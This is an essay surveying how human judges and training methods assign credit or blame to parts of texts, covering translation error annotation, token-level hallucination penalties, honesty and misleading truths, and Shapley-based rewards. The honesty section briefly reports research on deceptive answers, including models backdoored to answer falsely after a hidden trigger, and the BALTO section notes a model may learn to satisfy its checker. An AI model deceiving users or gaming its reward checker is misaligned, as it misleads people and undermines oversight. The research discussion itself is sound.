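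Machine translation is a good place to test whether human judges agree about the parts, because researchers have for years collected judgments of both the whole and the parts of the same texts. Much of the data comes from WMT, an annual competition between translation systems.

### Two ways to mark a translation

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, annotators highlight each error in a translation, give it a category such as grammar or omission, and call it minor or major. A major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to understand. Nobody gives the whole translation a score. A formula adds up fixed penalties instead:

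score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

This total can be divided among the errors only because the formula defines it as their sum. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, point out that it can be a poor measure of overall quality. A translation with two major errors scores −10. Repeating both the original text and its translation lowers the score to −20, although the translation is no worse.

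Error span annotation (ESA) was proposed as a simpler method than those that sort errors into categories. Annotators mark errors as minor or major, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. One translation in the tutorial has no wrong words but doesn't sound very natural. Annotators are instructed to mark nothing and give it about 70, so the roughly 30 missing points don't belong to any marked part.

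Since ESA annotators choose the score themselves, we can check whether the errors they mark predict it. Kocmi and colleagues compared 13 English-to-German translations of the same texts, 12 by machines and one by a person. A passage's score had a correlation of −0.52 with its number of major errors, but only −0.20 with its number of minor ones. Major errors alone therefore account for about 27 percent of the variation in scores. Counting each major error as 4.8 minor ones predicted the scores best, which is close to MQM's weight of 5.

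These results suggest that annotators base their scores partly on the errors they mark. But each annotator gave the score just after marking the errors, with the marks still on the screen. One person's score is harder to predict from another person's marks. Kocmi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of passages that two judges rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. When they compared ESA scores with the MQM penalties that a separate group had given the same passages, tau was 0.23 in one run and 0.25 in another. Ignoring ties, the two groups ranked about 62 percent of the pairs in the same order, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

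### How often the marks match

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement in three large collections of translations. For scores and numbers of errors, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if annotators agree perfectly, 0 if they disagree as much as they would by chance, and 0.5 if they disagree half as much as that. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions. Alpha was lower than this for nearly all the language pairs, both for the scores and for the numbers of major and minor errors. But Almaghout and colleagues think the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

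English to Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with an alpha above 0.90. About 60 percent of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and annotators had instructions to give a zero to any translation in the wrong variety. They agreed so closely because they didn't have to decide for themselves how heavily to penalize this fault.

Similar scores can also hide disagreement about the parts. If two annotators each mark two minor errors, both MQM scores are −2, even if they marked completely different words. To compare the marks themselves, Almaghout and colleagues used a measure called F1:

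F1 = 2 × (number of matching marks) / (first annotator's marks + second annotator's marks)

If one annotator marks four errors, the other marks six, and three of them match, F1 is 0.6. Under the most lenient rule, two marks match if they share a single character. A stricter rule counts how many characters the marks have in common. These are the results for pairs of human annotators:

| Collection | Any overlap | Shared characters | Both say major | Both say minor |
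| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT 2023, two language pairs, MQM | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Web pages, 70 language pairs, MQM | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| WMT 2025, 14 language pairs, ESA | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Even under the lenient rule, at most about half of the marks matched another annotator's mark. In two of the collections, annotators agreed more about major errors than minor ones, but in the web pages they agreed more about minor errors.

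People don't agree very well with themselves either. Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to mark the same documents again two months later. Only 29 percent of the errors overlapped between the two rounds, and 12 percent also had the same category and severity. Differences in taste between annotators can't explain this, though changes in each annotator's own taste over the two months could.

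The number of errors marked also depends on who is marking. When Kocmi and colleagues ran ESA with two groups, the first marked 0.45 errors per passage and the second marked 1.00. Yet the second group's average score was slightly higher, at 84.5 compared with 81.8. If the scores had been calculated from the marked errors with the MQM formula, the second group would have appeared to rate the translations lower.

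### Anchoring by earlier marks

Annotators might agree more if they could see each other's work. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators passages already marked for errors and asked them to delete, change or add marks as they saw fit. The existing marks were the translator's own, another translator's or a program's, and the translators didn't know which.

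Riley and colleagues also planted false marks in one document for each language pair. They chose one or two tokens that none of three earlier annotators had marked and labeled them as a major error with a random category. They expected the translators to keep almost none of these marks.

| Source of the mark | Kept unchanged, Chinese to English | Kept unchanged, English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
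| The same translator | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Another translator | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| A program | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Planted false marks | 12.8% | 24.8% |

A few people account for much of the problem. One English-to-German translator kept 78.8 percent of the false marks, while the median was 13.5 percent for English to German and 8.8 percent for Chinese to English. But professionals do sometimes accept an error mark on words that nobody had found fault with. This is anchoring, in which an earlier judgment biases a later one towards it.

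When people have seen the same error marks, their agreement is weak evidence that the marks are right. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a program mark likely errors before ESA annotators started. The rank correlation between different annotators' overall scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, perhaps because the marks drew attention to errors. Zouhar and colleagues treat the higher agreement as a sign of better annotation, but it could also come from everyone starting with the same marks.

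The annotators didn't simply accept what they saw. Zouhar and colleagues deliberately damaged some of the translations and left the damage unmarked, and annotators who had the program's help found it 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for annotators without help. Riley's translators were also selective, since they kept colleagues' marks far more often than false ones. (Some of the false marks were probably easy to reject, because a random category might call a perfectly good noun a punctuation error.)

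### Halo effects and essay marking

An overall impression can also change how people judge the parts, which psychologists call the halo effect. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who had a foreign accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm interview tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Some of those who disliked him thought instead that his accent and mannerisms had caused their dislike.

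A judge asked to explain a score may give reasons that did not cause it. A reader who is already annoyed with a translation may find more of its phrases awkward, and then sincerely give those phrases as the reason for a low score. The phrases marked as awkward would predict the score well even if they had not caused it.

Some translation data suggest that the halo effect doesn't fully explain judges' scores for the parts. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators mark errors and then give separate scores for accuracy and fluency. For errors that changed the meaning, Kendall's tau between the number of errors and the score was −0.65 for accuracy and −0.27 for fluency. For other errors, such as clumsy phrasing, it was −0.21 for accuracy and −0.61 for fluency. If a general impression had produced all the marks and scores,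 both kinds of error should have predicted both scores about equally well.

Teachers have long argued about whether to judge essays as wholes or in parts. In holistic scoring, a marker gives the essay one grade. In analytic scoring, the marker grades qualities such as ideas, organization and grammar separately, then adds up the grades. Analytic scoring raises the same question of how much each part contributes, although its parts are qualities of the essay rather than stretches of text.

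Readers can disagree widely about the overall quality of an essay. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton asked 53 readers from several professions to sort 300 student essays into nine grades, without telling them what standards to use. Ninety-four percent of the essays received at least seven different grades. The readers fell into groups that cared most about different things, such as ideas, mechanical errors or wording.

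Analytic scoring can reduce disagreement among markers. In *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they are analytic, written for the particular topic, and accompanied by examples or training. But if a rubric gives grammar 20 points out of 100, its author has already decided how much grammar matters, so some of the extra agreement comes from that decision. Some may also come from a halo effect, in which markers let an overall impression guide every grade.

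The choice of weights can also decide which text ranks first. In the study by Popov and colleagues, the human translation came first by less than a tenth of a point when accuracy and fluency counted equally. With the MQM formula and the same experts' marks, it came third, behind two machine translations.

### Why annotators disagree

Judges may disagree because errors are hard to find. Annotators in the original WMT 2024 evaluation spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and marked 0.65 errors. Popov's experts spent over six minutes on each passage and marked 4.66. A third group, which used the same ESA method as the WMT annotators but had to meet stricter language requirements, took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. The marking method therefore can't explain most of the gap.

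The experts marked 90 percent of the errors that the WMT annotators had marked, while the WMT annotators, who worked faster, marked only 21 percent of the experts' errors. The 90 percent is somewhat inflated, because a passage in which the WMT annotators marked nothing counts as fully covered. The comparison between the two slower groups is more informative. The experts covered 65 percent of the errors the other group marked, and that group covered 52 percent of the errors the experts marked. More time and skill clearly help people find errors, but even the slower groups disagreed substantially.

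*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators also mark errors more consistently across two translations when they see both at once. WMT (2026) planned to use a similar contrastive form of ESA for its 2026 competition.

Some of the disagreement also arises because annotators notice the same faults but highlight different words. The exact edges of the marks don't seem to matter much, though. Counting any overlap as a match, instead of counting shared characters, raises agreement by only 0.02 to 0.08 in the three collections.

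A more difficult case is a fault that has no single location. Kocmi and colleagues describe a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that uses the verb for entering data. Correcting the verb also means changing an auxiliary verb elsewhere in the sentence, so the annotator marked one mistake twice. If a translation calls the same vegetable a pumpkin in one sentence and a courgette in the next, one annotator might mark the first word and another the second. The two marks don't overlap, even though both annotators noticed the same inconsistency.

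People can also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found an English exam question that said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets". The German translation kept the mistake. An annotator could call this a translation error because it misleads the reader, or a correct translation of a faulty original. Clearer instructions would produce agreement by choosing one of these standards.

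The remaining explanation, that there is often nothing to find and annotators invent faults because someone asked them to look, is hard to reconcile with what happened when translators revised earlier marks. Riley and colleagues compared a translator who had revised their own marks with another who had revised a third person's, so neither had seen the other's starting point. After both had revised, F1 (here counted in characters, with half credit if they disagreed about severity) rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. Revision added many new marks, which makes chance overlap more likely. But the translators also agreed more often about which of two translations was better, which chance overlap can't easily explain.

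Besides human opinion, marked errors also predict how well language models answer translated questions. Thellmann and colleagues studied exam questions that a program had translated from English into other European languages. One Danish version turned a car's stopping distance into its stopping time, and a language model that could answer the English question got the Danish one wrong. Models' accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on questions with marked translation errors, even after allowing for how they did on the English originals. Programs made most of these marks, and the comparison isn't an experiment, but the marks are very probably related to real faults.

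### Repairing only the marked part

An experiment could separate most of these explanations better than comparing more marks would. An editor would repair a phrase that one annotator marked and another didn't, changing nothing else. New judges who have seen no marks would then score either the original or the repaired version. For comparison, the editor would also reword some phrases of similar length that nobody marked.

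If there was nothing wrong with the marked phrase, repairing it should raise the score no more than rewording an unmarked one. If the second annotator missed a real error, repairing it should raise the score. If the two annotators marked the same fault in different places, repairing either place should raise the score, and then repairing the other should add little or nothing.

Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, and the average ESA score fell from 79.5 to 52.6. The original scored higher than the damaged version in 86 percent of cases, but annotators marked the damage in only 56 percent. So in at least 30 percent of cases, the damaged version scored lower even though the annotator hadn't marked the damage. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because people's scores vary, but the result suggests that a part can affect a judgment without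 the judge marking it. Random words are much worse than most real errors, so we can't infer from this how much an awkward phrase would matter.

In *MQM-APE* (2025), Lu and colleagues use a language model to mark errors in a translation and repair each one. The model keeps a mark only if it judges the repaired version to be better. Because this test relies on the model's own judgment, human judges would still have to confirm that the repairs matter to readers.

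The experiment should also test combined repairs. For a translation with two faults, judges would score the original, two versions with one fault repaired in each, and a version with both repaired. If repairing one fault raises the score more when the other has also been repaired, no set of fixed penalties can describe the scores. Sarah Freedman found an effect like this in *How Characteristics of Student Essays Influence Teachers' Evaluations* (1979). She rewrote essays to make their content, organization, sentence structure and mechanics stronger or weaker, and had teachers grade the results holistically. Content and organization had the largest effects. Better mechanics and sentence structure helped mainly when the essay was well organized, so even teachers who agreed about every misplaced comma could not have named a fixed number of points to deduct for one in every essay.

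## Honesty: false statements and misleading wholes

False statements are the best case for giving credit to small parts of an answer. Whether a date is wrong doesn't depend on the text around it, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how many points an essay should lose for a misplaced comma. Most of an answer can be accurate even if a few words are false, and anyone with the right document can check which words are false.

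*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, meaning false or unsupported, when a small language model answered financial questions from documents. The average was 2.77 percent and the median was 1.87 percent, yet only about a third of the answers were free of errors. In an answer of 400 tokens, 2.77 percent is about 11 tokens, so a method that penalizes every token equally would also penalize the other 389.

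### From a false claim to a penalized token

BALTO tries to penalize only the wrong tokens. A second language model, the checker, lists the claims in an answer that a document could confirm or contradict, such as those about names, dates and amounts, and compares each with the document. If the document doesn't support a claim, the checker marks the smallest segment that makes it wrong, or the whole claim if it can't isolate one. In the developers' example, "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it marks only "11.4%". A program then finds the tokens that overlap the marked text.

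Each marked token gets a credit of −1. If an answer has N⁻ marked tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, each supported token gets

credit = N⁻ / N⁺

All other tokens get 0, including the accurate words inside a false claim. With 4 wrong tokens and 80 supported ones, for example, each supported token gets 0.05, so the rewards add up to 4 and balance the penalties. This is meant to teach the model to replace false statements with true ones rather than to say less. If an answer contains no errors, every token gets 0, so the model can't increase its reward by padding a good answer with safe facts.

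These are the results on the financial questions for a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of answers that made at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.

| Training | Answers with no unsupported claim | Answers with as many claims as before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.6% | – |
| Equal credit, based on whether the answer has any error | 90.2% | 39.1% |
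| Equal credit, based on the share of correct claims | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| FSPO, another token-level method | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |

BALTO was only slightly more accurate than the better form of equal credit, but its answers kept more information. On RAGTruth, a more general collection of questions and documents, it was clearly more accurate, with 98.4 percent of answers free of unsupported claims compared with 92.0 percent. However, its answers there kept slightly less information.

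The same checker judged the claims in training and in these tests, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the checker. People who examined 90 answers agreed with 81 percent of the checker's verdicts that a claim was unsupported, and the checker had caught 92 percent of the unsupported claims they found. A different language model compared whole answers and usually preferred BALTO's. The exception was when a smaller model answered the financial questions. In 57.7 percent of those comparisons, the judge preferred the answers from training with equal credit based on the share of correct claims.

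### Which word is wrong?

Suppose a company's revenue fell by 11.4 percent in 2023 and by 8.2 percent in 2024, and that its 2024 revenue was 11.4 percent below target. The sentence "Revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" is then false, and nobody who has seen the figures could reasonably deny it. But there are at least three ways to correct it:

| Part changed | Corrected sentence |
| --- | --- |
| The figure | Revenue declined by 8.2% in 2024. |
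| The year | Revenue declined by 11.4% in 2023. |
| The verb | Revenue missed its target by 11.4% in 2024. |

All three corrected sentences are true. If we keep the verb, either the figure or the year is wrong, depending on which of them we also keep. The facts make the original combination of words false, but they don't determine which part is wrong.

The user's question often determines which part of a false statement is the mistake. If she asked what happened to revenue in 2024, the mistake is the figure, and if she asked when revenue fell by 11.4 percent, it is the year. If she asked for a summary of the accounts, someone has to choose which part to call wrong. Li and colleagues had to choose when they prepared corrected answers to train some of the rival methods. They instructed a language model to change a wrong number if possible, then a name, then the wording nearby, and to delete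 the sentence only as a last resort.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a collection of errors in answers about images, uses another reasonable rule. Its annotators had to mark only the fewest characters that someone would need to edit or delete. In the revenue sentence, they would mark the last digit of the year, because changing 2024 to 2023 takes one character and changing 11.4 to 8.2 takes three. BALTO's checker would mark the revenue figure instead.

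Comparing continuations from the same prefix doesn't remove the ambiguity. The sentence can still become true until the year appears. If a model usually writes "2023" after "declined by 11.4% in", most of the blame falls on "2024", but if it always writes "2024" there, the blame falls on "11.4%".

### How researchers label hallucinations

Programs that detect hallucinations token by token learn from labels, which researchers make in very different ways. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small detectors to find errors in mathematical solutions. For the labels, four language models marked the passages they judged wrong, and the researchers combined the marks, giving more weight to the more reliable models.

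The test labels came from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, and a token counted as wrong if the average of their marks was above 0.5. If one model always marks a token and the other never does, the average is exactly 0.5 and the token counts as correct. With a cut-off of 0.4, the same token would count as a hallucination. The smallest detector reached an F1 of 64 out of 100 on one set of problems, compared with 55 for a general model about fifty times its size. GPT-5 scored 87, but the labels were partly based on its own marks.

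The detector in *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a language model over an answer with and without the source documents and compares the model's internal calculations for each token. Furumai and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth, where people had marked the unsupported passages, and on HalluRAG, where GPT-4o had judged only whole sentences. For HalluRAG, they therefore labeled every token of an unsupported sentence as a hallucination. Under that rule, every word of the sentence about revenue would count as a hallucination, including "in".

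Human marks can also be too broad. According to *Enoki* (2026), annotators often mark a phrase that contains the error instead of the error alone, which penalizes detectors that locate it more precisely. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) has a separate category for apparent misses that may be the annotator's fault, such as a marked fragment or a word that states no fact.

It is easier for detectors, as for translators, to tell whether a text has a fault than to mark exactly where it is. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 84.8 for deciding whether a RAGTruth answer contains a hallucination, but 63.3 for marking the right characters. When the marked passage is only a few words long, a one-token mistake can cut a detector's score from 1.0 to 0.2. Some of the gap must therefore come from disagreements about boundaries, but these two scores don't show how much.

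Some statements are false even though no single word in them is wrong. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark the errors in 40 false medical answers. The models agreed closely, with an F1 of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a human expert who checked 18 of the marked passages fully accepted only one. Most of the answers reversed the conclusion of a study. According to one answer, the design of one part of an artificial knee was decisive and the type of another part made no difference. The study had found the opposite, and changing any single word would not correct the answer.

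To get reliable labels, Chen and colleagues took 300 supported statements and had a language model put one error in each. Each error's location is well defined because we know which words it replaced. When a model writes a false sentence on its own, there is no original to compare it with.

### Why a penalty of one?

BALTO's scores for the marked tokens also involve choices. A wrong figure that the software splits into four tokens gets four times the total penalty of a wrong name that fits into one, even if the name matters more to the reader. The reward for a true statement depends on the errors around it. In the example with 80 supported tokens, the reward for each would rise from 0.05 to 0.25 if 20 tokens were wrong instead of 4.

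These would be strange measures of how much a true statement contributes to an answer. They make more sense as training rules, and Li and colleagues tested several alternatives on the financial questions:

| Version of BALTO | Answers with no unsupported claim | Answers with as many claims as before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| Penalizes the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
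| No reward for supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Half the usual reward | 87.5% | 43.4% |
| Twice the usual reward | 90.2% | 54.1% |
| Reward of 1 for every supported token | 49.6% | 77.4% |

The balanced rule worked best overall, and a large fixed reward mainly encouraged the model to make more claims. Marking a small segment worked better than marking the whole claim. That supports penalizing "11.4%" alone rather than the full sentence about revenue, but the experiment didn't test whether penalizing "2024" would have worked as well.

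### Truth, faithfulness and honesty

BALTO trains a model to be faithful to a document, which isn't the same as telling the truth. One of its tests uses documents with deliberately altered facts, and the model scores well if it gives the altered answer instead of the real one. BALTO raised the score on this test from 70.6 to 80.2. Someone who wants a summary of a document may need this kind of faithfulness, but the summary will repeat any errors in the document.

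Honesty is different because it depends partly on the speaker. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses an earlier distinction by Owain Evans and colleagues, who call an AI system truthful if what it states is true and honest if it believes what it states. On this view, a person who repeats a train timetable without knowing that it changed yesterday is honest but wrong. We can't distinguish this person from someone who says the same words knowing about the change just by checking the words against the facts.

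It is harder to find out what a language model believes, if it believes anything. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models how likely their answers were to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. Models tended to report low belief in their deceptive answers. When the researchers instructed models to give false answers, reported belief separated deceptive answers from others with a score of up to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without such an instruction, the best score was 0.89. But some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger, such as a woman's name, reported high belief in their false answers. These reports are useful evidence, but each one concerns a whole answer and does not measure the honesty of its separate words.

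Honesty also depends on the listener. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define an honest act as one that gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In a conversation meant to share information, the speaker must therefore say what they believe, but also say enough, stay relevant and be clear, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975.

They add that a speaker should consider how much the listener has at stake. A woman who has seen a good forecast can honestly tell a friend that it won't rain if he is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If he is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous, she should add that she could be wrong, even though her evidence and belief are the same in both cases.

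The same sentence can even be honest towards one listener and dishonest towards another. In one of their examples, Moritz tells two friends, Bella and Kin, to meet at 16.15. Bella is always fifteen minutes late, and he wants her to arrive at 16.30. Kin knows about the trick and understands that the real time is 16.30, so Moritz misleads only Bella. We have to say which listener we mean before we can give his sentence an honesty score.

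Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that only someone we can properly treat as a person can be honest or dishonest, and they leave open whether an AI system could ever qualify. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this question by counting an output as deceptive if it systematically gives people false beliefs, whatever caused it. That definition is easier to apply to chatbots, but it still depends on how the output affects a listener.

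### A dishonest answer with no false words

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take their clearest example of a misleading truth from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. John has just started going out with Mary and asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

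If we applied BALTO to Mary's reply, with the facts about Valentino as the document, the checker would find no wrong tokens, so every token would get 0. Yet John will probably conclude that she hasn't seen Valentino. If John had asked how Valentino was, the same words would have been a good answer.

Suppose a judge who knows all this scores the honesty of several possible replies. These scores are invented:

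| Mary's reply | Score |
| --- | --- |
| She declines to answer | 0 |
| She mentions only the illness | −8 |
| She mentions only the date | 10 |
| She mentions the illness and the date | 10 |
| She says "No" | −10 |

The sentence about the illness lowers the score by 8 compared with declining to answer, but raises it by 2 compared with saying "No". It does no harm if Mary also mentions the date. When Saint Athanasius met his persecutors on a river and they asked where Athanasius was, he replied that Athanasius was not far away. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues similarly consider this reply dishonest, but less so than an outright lie.

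Each of these differences is well defined once we accept the scores and name the alternative, but none shows that the sentence about the illness has a fault of its own. We could also ask which words mislead John. "Sick with mononucleosis" probably matters more than "two weeks", because a serious illness suggests that Valentino wasn't seeing anyone. An experiment could test this by changing one phrase at a time and asking listeners what they infer. It would measure which words produced the false belief, but those words would still be true.

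Longer plans raise the same difficulty. In another example from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Melanie helps a man and speaks to him cooperatively so that he will trust her and she can steal his money. Each helpful act seems honest by itself. To explain the case, they borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that one action can have several true descriptions. A man who moves a pump handle may also be pumping water and poisoning a household. Similarly, Melanie is both helping her victim and deceiving him about whether he can trust her.

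On their account, an act can therefore give some reason for trust when considered alone and reason for distrust when considered as part of the plan. This resembles the dispute between Moore and Dancy over whether a part keeps its value inside a whole. The disagreement seems less important here, because we can say which description of the act we are judging.

Even what a speaker believes at the time may not settle whether he is deceiving anyone. Cooper, a detective, wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat, and then tells the members so. Because he took the pill to deceive them, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count his statement as an honest means to a dishonest end. A judge who heard only the statement would miss the deception, even knowing exactly what Cooper believed at that moment.

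### Blame for what an answer leaves out

Mary misleads John partly through what she doesn't say. Omissions are hard to test because, as Shi and colleagues point out, someone must first specify what the speaker should have said. They surveyed 50 tests of deception and related errors in language models. All 50 covered false statements, but only nine covered omissions, and only three touched on true statements that mislead.

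Every answer leaves out almost everything that is true, so we need a standard for which omissions matter, and that standard depends partly on the speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client isn't being dishonest, as long as she doesn't mislead the court, but a friend who did the same might be. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that people haven't settled which role a chatbot has, since they use the same system as a friend, a research assistant and a doctor. Informed judges may therefore disagree about whether an omission was dishonest before anyone tries to assign blame for it.

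Suppose the person with the sore back mentions that she takes blood thinners, and the chatbot replies only, "Ibuprofen should help with the pain. I hope you feel better soon." Assume that it had the information about the danger of combining the two and should have given it. The fault is clearly the missing warning, which has no tokens to penalize. Nor does the warning have a definite place, since the chatbot could have put it before the recommendation, right after it or at the end.

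A trainer can still ask where the chance of a warning fell. Suppose the judge gives 1 to an answer with the warning and 0 to an answer without it. After recommending ibuprofen, the policy adds the warning half the time. Otherwise it writes the good wishes, after which it may still add the warning. The token's advantage, the change in expected score when the policy writes it, then assigns the blame as follows:

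| Chance of a warning after the good wishes | Good wishes | Ending the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 90% | −0.05 | −0.9 |

In the middle row, for example, the chance of a warning falls from 60 percent after the recommendation to 20 percent after the good wishes, so the good wishes lose 0.4. The token that ends the answer loses the remaining 0.2.

The patient receives the same two sentences in all three cases, but the blame moves from "I hope you feel better soon" to the token that ends the answer. If the policy almost never returns to medical advice after a kind remark, the remark is blamed for changing the subject. The calculation correctly finds where the policy's chance of giving the warning fell, which can help a trainer teach it to give the warning, but hoping that a patient feels better is not dishonest.

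The method fails more seriously when a model conceals something every time. If the model never gives the warning, the expected score is 0 from the start and stays there, so no token is penalized. A model that usually gives the warning but omits it once would get a large penalty for that answer.

The calculation also can't distinguish concealment from ignorance. Suppose one model doesn't know about the danger and sometimes gives the warning by luck, while another knows and sometimes hides it. If they write every sentence with the same probabilities and the judge checks only for the warning, their tokens get the same credits. The judge could penalize only the model that knew, but she would have to identify the dishonesty from the model's knowledge and the whole answer, and the advantage would only spread her verdict over the tokens.

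A dishonest choice can also come before the answer begins. Mary may have decided to hide the date before she spoke, and Cooper decided to deceive the society before he took the pill. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and one might write that it had better not mention the danger. If a warning became much less likely after that sentence, the sentence would be a much better candidate for the dishonest part than the good wishes, because it both states the intention and changes the outcome. If a model left out the warning without writing down such a plan, the trainer would have no such sentence to find.

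## Helpfulness: parts that need, replace or spoil each other

A wrong date is wrong for every reader, but how much a sentence helps depends on what the reader is trying to do. In the back-pain answer, sentence B (the warning about blood thinners) could prevent serious bleeding in someone who takes them, and does nothing for someone who takes no other medicine. Suppose we score the answer separately for these two readers, with invented figures:

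| Reader | A (the ibuprofen) alone | A and B | What B adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes blood thinners | −10 | 5 | 15 |
| Takes no other medicine | 10 | 10 | 0 |

What B adds to A is well defined for each reader. A judge who doesn't know who is asking has to average over the possible readers. If one in ten of them takes blood thinners, B adds 1.5 points on average, and if half of them do, it adds 7.5. Two judges who agree about all the medicine can therefore disagree about how much B adds because they have different estimates of how many readers take blood thinners.

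One remedy is to score an answer for a particular person. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) derives a list of criteria from each user's history and scores an answer by the share of those criteria it meets, so the same answer can score differently for two users. But the parts of an answer can still depend on each other even when we know exactly who is asking and why.

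### Recipes and restaurants

Suppose a beginner asks how to make pancakes, and the answer has two steps, mixing the batter and frying it. Neither step is any use to him without the other, so each scores 0 alone and the two together score 10. Another user asks where to have dinner tonight, and the chatbot suggests two equally good restaurants. Either suggestion alone would score 10, and the two together also score 10, because she needs only one.

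| | Either part alone | Both parts | Lost by removing one part | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps of a recipe | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Two restaurants | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 and 5 |

The loss from removing one part is well defined in both cases, and an editor needs to know it. She can cut a restaurant to save space, but not a step of the recipe. The Shapley value doesn't show this difference because it gives every part 5 points.

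These figures also depend on the user's purpose. If the cook already knows how to fry a pancake, the batter recipe alone is worth 10. If the restaurants are often full, a second suggestion is useful as a backup.

### Sharing a reward among several suggestions

Chatbots often offer several suggestions at once, and GRPO gives all of them the same credit, so a bad suggestion gets more credit when it appears beside a good one. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the reward among the suggestions. It defines the value of a set as the score of its best suggestion, or 0 if the set is empty, and gives each suggestion its Shapley value.

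This is easy to calculate. If the scores from best to worst are R₁ to R_K, and R_{K+1} is 0, the suggestion in place j gets

share of j = (R_j − R_{j+1}) / j + (R_{j+1} − R_{j+2}) / (j + 1) + … + (R_K − R_{K+1}) / K

Suppose a user would rate three suggestions 5, 4 and 3. Any of them would have earned the first 3 points, so each gets 1. Only the best two could have earned the fourth point, so they get half each, and the best one gets all of the fifth. The shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 5. The method then multiplies each share by the number of suggestions, to keep the rewards about as large as before, and uses the result as the reward for every token in that suggestion. If suggestions are only right or wrong, the right ones split all the credit equally.

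Removing only the best suggestion would lower the set's value from 5 to 4, while removing either one of the others would leave it at 5.

Ai and colleagues argue that Shapley values suit suggestions better than tokens, because swapping two suggestions leaves a user with the same choices, while swapping two words usually changes what a sentence means. Their definition of a set's value assumes that the user can recognize the best suggestion. This is reasonable for computer code, which the user can run, but less so for medical advice. A patient might follow a dangerous suggestion, yet under this definition it would never lower the set's value.

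They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to make four suggestions per request. Besides GRPO, they tried a winner-takes-all rule, which gives credit only to the best among the four suggestions. Summaries and code scored between 0 and 1. A film's score was the user's own rating out of 5, or 0 if the user had not rated it.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Winner takes all | ShapE-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
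| Summarizing scientific papers | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Writing code | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Recommending films, with the user's past ratings | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Recommending films, without them | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

ShapE-GRPO did best on every task. When it had users' past ratings, it also levelled off sooner, after about 160 training steps compared with about 240 for GRPO. The winner-takes-all rule did worse than equal credit throughout, so sharing credit with the runners-up seems to help a model learn. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value is only one way to divide credit.

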